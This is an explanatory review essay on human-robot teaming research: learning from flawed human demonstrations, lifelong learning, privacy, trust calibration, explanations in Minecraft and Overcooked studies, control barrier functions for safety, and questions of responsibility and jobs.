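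For the 2022 experiment, 76 people supplied the data to train the network, and 42 others then taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. Each of the 42 used three methods in random order. In behavioural cloning, the car learns to copy the person's driving, but a small mistake can take it into a situation the person never demonstrated. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) was designed to address this weakness. The car drives, the person corrects it, and the car retrains on all the corrections so far. This works well with expert corrections, but ordinary people often give poor ones. The third method was DAgger with MIND MELD's adjustments.

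Cars trained with MIND MELD reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with behavioural cloning (p < 0.001 for both). By the seventh attempt, every car trained with MIND MELD had reached the ball at least once, which was not true of either alternative. The advantage over DAgger correlated with how late or early people tended to steer (r = 0.36, p = 0.017), as expected if the method works by correcting their timing. People rated their workload about eight points lower with MIND MELD than with DAgger, although they were doing the same job, perhaps because it feels easier to teach a car that improves.

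Schrum and colleagues also report that the adjustments improved the 42 people's corrections by 37.6%. This figure is weaker evidence than the success on the new task, because it comes from the calibration drives that the software had used to learn their styles. The new task still resembled those drives, however. Most participants were students, and their average age was about 22. Each correction was a single number, the angle of the wheel, whereas people correcting a robot arm with several joints could make many more kinds of mistakes.

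A deeper difficulty is that MIND MELD uses planning software to define what counts as an error. Some people may steer early because they like to leave a wide margin around obstacles, and MIND MELD would treat this as a mistake and remove it. That does no harm if everyone agrees the aim is to reach the ball quickly, but there is no correct answer to how close a robot should pass to someone in a kitchen.

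A robot could help people give better corrections rather than repair bad ones itself. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) developed a version in which the robot works out a person's teaching style and then tells them how to improve. This has the advantage of keeping people in charge of what the robot learns.

### The "spherical human"

In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (2024), Gombolay argues that robots that learn from people remain in laboratories partly because robotics researchers assume that people are oracles with no cognitive biases. He calls this idealised person a "spherical human", after the joke about a physicist who simplifies a farming problem by assuming a spherical cow.

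Gombolay notes that people often do something different from what they say they do, and that experts may not think in rules they could explain. In one early study, pilots flew the same task so differently that it was more practical to learn a separate policy from each than to pool their data. People also misunderstand how robots perceive and decide, and they can become worse teachers if they can only watch a robot try and fail. Natarajan and colleagues add that behaviour is influenced by trust, stress, physical ability, tiredness, caffeine and alcohol, and that existing models cover only a few of these at once. They also note that a team can perform badly because its members misunderstand each other, as when a robot and a person both fetch the same part.

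Gombolay is right that the idealised teacher doesn't exist, but his lab's methods simplify people too. Any useful model has to leave something out, so these methods should be judged by whether they leave out what matters for the job. MIND MELD assumes that a person errs in the same way from one task to the next. Another method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression, adds random noise to a robot's imitation of a person, measures how much worse the robot becomes, and extrapolates backwards to behaviour better than the person's own. This makes sense if the person's faults resemble noise, but it seems much less likely to help with a consistent fault, such as a driver always being late.

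A newer method from the lab addresses a different gap in the data, which is that demonstrations don't show which of their aspects matter. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024), which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025, combines demonstrations with a vision-language model, an AI system that processes both images and text. The model receives a description of the task, the simulator's code and pictures of a demonstration, then writes a program that calculates relevant features, such as speed or distance from a handle. Inverse reinforcement learning sets the weight of each feature, raising it if the feature is more prominent in the demonstrations than in the robot's own attempts and lowering it if the feature is less prominent. Finally, the vision-language model receives the remaining differences between the demonstrations and the robot's attempts and revises its list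 of features.

On nine simulated tasks, ELEMENTAL scored 42.3% higher on average than EUREKA, a method in which a language model writes the entire reward function from text alone. It did better on eight of the nine, including one where EUREKA produced no working program, which Chen, Moorman and Gombolay counted as a 100% improvement. Without that task, the average gain is about 35%. They also report that ELEMENTAL generalised 41.3% better to new versions of a task in which a four-legged robot runs. This average includes the original version, and the gain over the three altered versions alone is about 47%.

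ELEMENTAL took about two and a half times as long to run. The tests used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the gap between the two approaches may be quite different now. More importantly for human-robot teams, the demonstrations came from trained computer policies, not people. Performance usually fell when the model saw pictures of poor demonstrations. The experiment shows that a vision-language model can help interpret good examples, but it did not test the late, hesitant or clumsy ones that Gombolay had warned about.

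### Working together for months

Over months, a robot has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Training a neural network on something new changes the same internal settings that produced its earlier skills, so it may lose those skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Researchers have found ways to reduce it, but Natarajan and colleagues point out that few have been tried in teams, where a robot may have to learn from a teammate in the middle of a job.

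*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FLAIR, a method that first tries to reproduce each new demonstration as a weighted mixture of strategies it has already learned. A push in table tennis, for example, can be a mixture of topspin and slice. If no mixture comes close enough, FLAIR trains a new strategy and keeps it if it matches the demonstration better than the mixtures do. In three simulated tasks, FLAIR scored 57% higher on average than the best earlier method and needed 78% fewer practice runs to match a demonstration than training a new strategy did.

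In a test with 100 demonstrations, FLAIR needed only 6 to 17 strategies, depending on the task. However, 95 of the demonstrations were random mixtures of five policies, which suits a method that looks for mixtures. The evidence from people is more persuasive. A robot arm imitated the table-tennis strokes of 28 participants, who rated FLAIR's version above one learned from scratch for playing the ball well (66.9 against 56.6) and for matching their style (96.6 against 90.0). FLAIR may still forget what it has learned, because its estimate of the shared goal keeps changing as it learns.

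People also get faster with practice, and their preferences and habits change. If MIND MELD learned that a driver steers half a second late, and the driver then learned to steer on time, the old adjustment would make correct steering half a second early. A scheduler can detect that a worker has become faster by timing them, but a robot needs new tasks with known answers to detect that a teacher has improved. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses part of this problem by inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning, whereas the earlier work on human bias that it cites treats a person's policy as fixed.

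Some preferences become clear only when a person uses the robot. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, a 2025 paper from Gombolay's lab, Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues note that people find it hard to specify their needs to a home robot in advance, so their robot learns from the times when a person intervenes.

Studies that last for months could show how well any of this works, but they are rare because robots break down, every household is different, and the equipment is expensive. A study of 40 homes for six months each would take four years with five robots. Robots have worked for long periods in cardiac rehabilitation, autism therapy and education, with some benefits, but their interactions with people were fairly limited. The newer research does not add long-term evidence. Callaghan and colleagues studied short teaching sessions, and FLAIR's "lifelong" learning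 refers to a long sequence of demonstrations rather than long-term interaction with people.

### What a robot has to record

The data a robot must record to adapt to a person depends on its job. For a driving task, this might be camera images, the car's movements and the person's corrections. In a home, it could include conversations, daily routines, health and the layout of every room. Georgia Tech describes the lab's plans for robots that a spouse, an adult child or a nurse could program to help older adults stay in their homes. The person who programs such a robot may then disagree with the person it records about what it should remember.

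Even limited data about a person can reveal more than its purpose requires. The numbers MIND MELD used to describe a person's steering also correlated weakly with their experience with video games (ρ = 0.19, p = 0.038). This is harmless in itself, but a profile of how someone moves could also reflect illness, tiredness or drinking.

Natarajan and colleagues discuss several technical protections for privacy. In *federated learning*, each robot trains on its own recordings and sends only the changes to its model to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. The recordings stay in the home, though the changes can still reveal something about them. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with data it cannot read. *Differential privacy* adds random noise so that the result would be almost the same without any one person's data. Including one person may multiply the probability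 of any result by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. If ε is 0.1, that makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Differential privacy works well for learning that people in general tend to steer late, but it hides facts about individuals, so a server couldn't learn that one particular person steers half a second late. A sensible compromise would be to train the shared network across many homes and keep each person's profile on their own robot. MIND MELD is well suited to this because it already separates the shared network from the personal profiles.

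That would still leave the user with little control. Natarajan and colleagues observe that these techniques don't let people decide what information goes to the server. They also don't limit what the robot records. Someone might be happy for a robot to learn how they cook but not when they sleep, or might want it to forget a visitor's conversation. Changing ε would not satisfy either wish. The robot would need settings its owner can understand, a record the owner can inspect, and a way to delete part of that record without losing everything the robot has learned.

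## Trust, explanations, safety and responsibility

People are unlikely to let a robot record their habits, or to leave part of a job to it, unless they trust it. Natarajan and colleagues' argument about trust rests on four claims:

1. Teams succeed only if people trust the robot and are willing to work with it.
2. Designers who aim only at winning users' trust can raise it without making the robot trustworthy.
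3. Transparency helps people judge whether a robot deserves trust.
4. Transparency costs attention, which people may not have to spare.

More trust in a robot can make a team perform worse, even when the robot is fairly good. Suppose a robot is right 90% of the time on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, the two kinds are equally common, and a person is right 75% of the time on both. A sceptic who never defers to the robot gets 75% right. Persuading them to trust it completely, and so always defer, would lower that to 70%, while persuading them to defer only on easy cases would raise it to 82.5%.

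Calibrated trust also takes some skill. If the person recognises each kind of case correctly with probability *q*, and defers to the robot whenever a case looks easy, the team's accuracy is 62.5% plus 20 percentage points times *q*. Someone who is guessing (*q* = 0.5) gets 72.5%, which is worse than ignoring the robot. Deferring improves accuracy only when *q* exceeds 0.625. An explanation is useful here if it raises *q*, but not if it only makes the robot more likeable.

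### The Minecraft experiments

Gombolay's lab used *Minecraft* to test the claims about transparency. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments, which the team first presented in 2021. A person and a simulated robot worked together on a four-level house made of 89 pieces. The robot gathered and crafted materials, but only the person could build. They could not talk, though the person could always see the robot's view of the world. The robot used one small decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, to guess what the person was doing, and a second tree to choose its next action based on that guess.

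In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's status, or the full tree with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted with SAGAT questions about situational awareness. Explanations did not help people perceive the current scene, which they could already see. Both kinds helped them understand the robot's decisions (p < 0.05 for the phrase, p < 0.001 for the tree), and the tree also helped them predict its behaviour (p < 0.05). Part of this gain is unsurprising, because some questions were about which features the robot took into account, and the tree displays them.

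The second experiment measured how quickly people finished the house. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of *Minecraft* experience built it once alone and then three times with a robot, once under each condition. The researchers told them they would meet three different robots, but all three ran the same program. Half the participants saw explanations only of the robot's own actions, and half also saw its guesses about what the participant was doing.

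Solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers labelled 17 people experts and 13 novices. Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree (p < 0.05 for both), and the tree gave them no benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without (p < 0.05). They also took longer when the display included the robot's guesses about them, which made no significant difference to novices. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict what a cooperative robot would do, so reading the explanations only distracted them.

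These results do not very strongly support a warning against giving everyone the same explanation, because the researchers divided the participants after seeing the clusters, both groups were small, and even the "novices" knew the game. Natarajan and colleagues also conclude that the trees impose a significant cognitive load, which makes them impractical for rapid decisions. That load could plausibly explain why the experts built more slowly, but workload was not among the ratings that differed significantly.

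The ratings that did differ are good evidence for the claim about winning trust. People considered the robot with the tree more intelligent than the one with no explanation and felt closer to it, although both ran the same program. The tree also raised trust among people who saw only the robot's own policy. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, even though explanations slowed the experts down.

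In the review, Natarajan and colleagues cite the wrong paper for the Minecraft finding. Their citation, reference 150, is a 2020 paper by Paleja and others on learning scheduling policies from demonstrations. The Minecraft paper is reference 95, which they cite for the unrelated point that physical capability affects behaviour.

Another experiment found less evidence that explanations have drawbacks. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), 72 people worked with a virtual robot in a simulated rescue. The robot either stayed silent, reported what it was doing, reported what it was doing and explained why, or adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. Communication increased trust and understanding, with no evidence of higher workload. Explanations also made people rely on the robot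 more. Whether that helps depends on when they rely on it. In the example above, each unnecessary deferral on a hard case cuts the chance of a right answer from 75% to 50%.

### Changing the robot's rules

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let some people edit a machine partner's decision tree instead of only reading it. Fifty people played *Overcooked*, with four rounds in each of two kitchens. Ten people used each of five methods:

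- They edited the tree between rounds.
- The program retrained itself on their play for five minutes between rounds, then showed them its tree.
- They saw a tree that never changed.
- They played with the same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- They played with a neural network that had trained with many simulated partners and that they could not inspect.

In a kitchen where a barrier forced the partners to pass items to each other, the neural network scored significantly higher than all four tree-based methods. In a larger kitchen, where cooperation was optional but earned more, people who edited the tree did better than those who only saw it, and not significantly worse than those with the network. Seeing the tree without being able to edit it had no measurable benefit over not seeing it. People who edited the tree also improved over the four rounds in this kitchen, as did people whose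 program retrained itself.

In simulations of the larger kitchen before the experiment, the network averaged 295 points and the tree 171, while a pair of simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408. The network's higher scores in the experiment therefore show that the researchers could not yet train readable rules to play as well, not that readable rules harm a team. Editing also suited some people much better than others. Participants familiar with decision trees improved more in one of the kitchens, and ratings of the editing tool ranged from good to poor.

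In the larger kitchen, people trusted the network more than the hidden tree, although they could inspect neither. They generally rated better-performing partners higher. Explanations are therefore not necessary for trust, though they might still help people notice when a robot is about to make a mistake. Neither this experiment nor the Minecraft ones measured whether people relied on the robot at the right times.

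### Explaining before and after

If explanations distract people during a task, a robot can provide them at other times. Christopher Miller (2021) developed this idea, *displaced transparency*, in *Trust, Transparency, Explanation, and Planning*. He argued that teams can maintain high trust with very little explanation during a task if they have thorough explanation before and after it. Natarajan and colleagues also cite a different researcher, Tim Miller, and call both "Miller", so the two are easy to confuse. They cite Tim Miller's work on explanation in the social sciences when they warn against ignoring the operator, the task and the environment.

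A rescue crew could learn in a briefing that its robot often fails to detect glass doors. During the search, the robot would send only short messages such as "corridor 4 blocked", and afterwards it could show why it had chosen the east stairs. The briefing would help the crew tell which situations are easy or hard for the robot without having to read a decision tree during the search, but it would not prepare them for a failure that nobody had foreseen.

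The 2024 *Overcooked* experiment is a reason for caution. People saw the trees between rounds, when they had time to read them, and still did not benefit from just viewing them. But the original trees had only two or three possible outcomes, so there was little to explain. With ten people per method, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose aiming for sufficient trust, an approach they call "satisficing". They divide trust into beliefs about a robot's capability, predictability and integrity, and argue that the amount a team needs changes during a mission. A slow robot mapping an empty building requires less trust than an unreliable drone flying near civilians. If people trust the robot too little, it can try to earn more trust, or a person can take greater control so that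 the task requires less. If they trust it too much, it should warn them about its limits.

Transferring control is the most attractive part of this proposal. If the robot in the earlier example could identify its hard cases and hand them to the person, the team would reach 82.5% even if the person could not tell hard cases from easy ones. But detecting when it is unreliable may be as difficult for the robot as solving the hard cases.

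Webb and Hunt also want robots to estimate trust during a mission from behaviour, such as how closely a person's movements match a robot's. In an experiment with 22 people, each working with two robots, this synchrony correlated with changes in reported trust in the robot they used most. A correlation in such a small group does not yet make synchrony a dependable measure of trust. Using the estimate to prompt trust-building behaviour is also risky, because a robot could learn to do whatever raises the estimate. This would automate the problem of designing only for trust. "Sufficient" trust should therefore depend on how reliable the robot is, as well as on how much trust the mission needs.

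### Physical and perceived safety

*Physical safety* means the robot does not injure people or damage its surroundings. *Perceived safety* means people feel safe near it. A new owner may be afraid of a harmless robot, while an experienced worker may be comfortable beside a dangerous one.

A *control barrier function* is one way to provide physical safety while letting the robot keep working. The function, *h*, assigns each situation a number that is zero or more if the situation is safe and negative if it is dangerous. The robot may take an action only if the rate of change of *h*, plus α(*h*), is at least zero, where α is a function that increases with *h* and equals zero when *h* does. The robot may therefore move towards danger, but more slowly the closer it gets.

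For example, let *h* be the distance between the robot and the person, minus 0.5 m, and let α(*h*) be *h* divided by one second. The gap may then close no faster than α(*h*), whoever is moving. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from 1.5 m away, at up to 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m away, and not at all from 0.5 m away. If a person 0.7 m away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.8 m/s or more, and the guarantee fails if a wall behind the robot prevents this.

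An engineer can specify a minimum distance more easily than a safe tilt for a cup of coffee near a particular person's arm. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Chen and Gombolay, 2022), the lab trained a neural network to estimate the barrier function *h* from examples, then penalised the robot's policy for breaking the safety rule based on it. Collisions fell from 61% to 31% of runs for a simulated drone, and from 58% to 49% in the easier of two car tasks. Code generated the dangerous examples, so the experiments did not test whether people could teach a robot their limits.

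Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, replaced the penalty with a check before every move:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the software treats every situation in the demonstration as safe.
2. The person shows what feels nearly dangerous, for instance by moving an arm around the stationary robot. Nobody has to demonstrate a collision.
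3. A neural network learns a function that is positive for the safe examples and negative for the nearly dangerous ones.
4. Before each move, the software generates possible actions from the robot's policy, predicts their results and discards those that break the barrier rule.
5. It averages the remaining actions to keep the robot on its task. If too few remain, it searches more widely, and if the average is itself unsafe, it takes the nearest safe action.

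The researchers tried this on a robot that cut food with a knife while a person's arm was nearby. In ten runs, it never touched the arm and finished the job nine times, while each of two methods without the check was dangerous in all ten. With only ten runs, though, the robot's true rate of touching the arm could still be as high as about one run in four. In a simulated problem with a known answer, the learned function classified 4.1% of unsafe situations as safe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no absolute guarantee.

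Twelve people then taught a robot to serve coffee and showed it their own limits for arm distance and cup tilt. The researchers compared limits learned from each person with limits learned from the whole group. Personal limits scored slightly higher for perceived safety when the robot's serving policy came from everyone's demonstrations (36.4 out of 42, against 35.8), but lower when it came from one person's (33.2 against 35.4). None of the differences was significant, so the experiment does not show that personal limits make people feel safer.

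Learning limits this way also risks confusing perceived safety with physical safety. A timid user would teach the robot to keep inconveniently far away, but an overconfident user could teach it to come dangerously close. A sensible design would let users tighten an engineer's limits but never loosen them. Work on learning these functions from data has continued with *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026).

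Safety standards set some of the outer limits for industrial robots. Natarajan and colleagues cite the 2011 editions of ISO 10218 and a 2016 supplement on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066. They object that rules for stopping, slowing down or limiting force become ambiguous in changing surroundings. A 2025 revision replaced those editions and incorporated the supplement's main requirements. It also added cybersecurity requirements and stated more explicitly how reliable safety functions must be.

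The revision refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots because safety depends on the whole job; a gentle arm is no longer safe when it holds a knife. This partly answers the objection, since the people who install a robot must assess its tool, task and surroundings together. However, the revision includes no method for certifying a limit that a neural network learned from twelve coffee drinkers.

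### Responsibility, bias and jobs

Natarajan and colleagues ask who is responsible when people and robots fail together. They note that the possibility of robots becoming moral agents complicates the question, but they do not propose an answer. Suppose a rescue robot reports that a corridor is clear, a rescuer believes it, and the floor collapses. The manufacturer may have overstated what the sensors can detect, the commander may have sent the robot into conditions it was not built for, and the rescuer may have ignored a warning.

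Webb and Hunt would decide as much as possible before the mission. Their plan would specify what the robot may do alone, when control passes to a person, and what users, commanders, technicians and manufacturers are each responsible for. People would still make any choices between values. For instance, a robot watching a building should ask a person whether to leave its post to help a civilian escape.

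Assigning responsibility in a written plan beforehand is better than looking for somebody to blame afterwards, but the assignment can be unfair. If the robot hands over control a second before a collision, the person becomes formally responsible without having had time to understand the situation. The plan should require enough warning for the person to act, and the robot should record who had control and what information it had given them.

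Design choices can also favour some people over others. Natarajan and colleagues warn that giving voice assistants female voices by default can reinforce stereotypes, and that preferences about personal space vary with culture and personality. They recommend personalising designs or tailoring them to a particular population, but caution against grouping people in harmful ways. The lab's own studies could introduce bias because they included few women. Ten of the twelve people in the coffee study were men, so if men and women preferred different distances, the group's limits would mostly reflect men's preferences. Women made up less than a fifth of the participants in both Minecraft experiments.

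The review discusses jobs only briefly. Robots might take over dangerous, tiring and repetitive work and leave people freer for creative tasks, but Natarajan and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that needs testing. They add that people who work with the new robots will need training in what the robots cannot do.

Gombolay and coauthors also cite an experiment from their lab as evidence that people prefer human partners. In *Effects of Social Factors and Team Dynamics on Adoption of Collaborative Robot Autonomy*, Schrum, Neville and colleagues (2021) used a LEGO-building task as a stand-in for factory work. They examined how willingness to work with a robot instead of a human co-worker depended on rapport with that co-worker, how humanlike the robot was, and factors such as trust and personality. People were less willing to choose the robot when they had established rapport with the co-worker,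 and when teamwork with the robot felt less fluent.

So the preference depended on the circumstances, and better coordination might weaken it, but rapport is harder for an engineer to change. An employer who replaces one member of a close-knit pair with a robot should probably expect more resistance than one who assigns a robot to a newcomer, though building LEGO with someone for an hour is a poor model of working with them for years.
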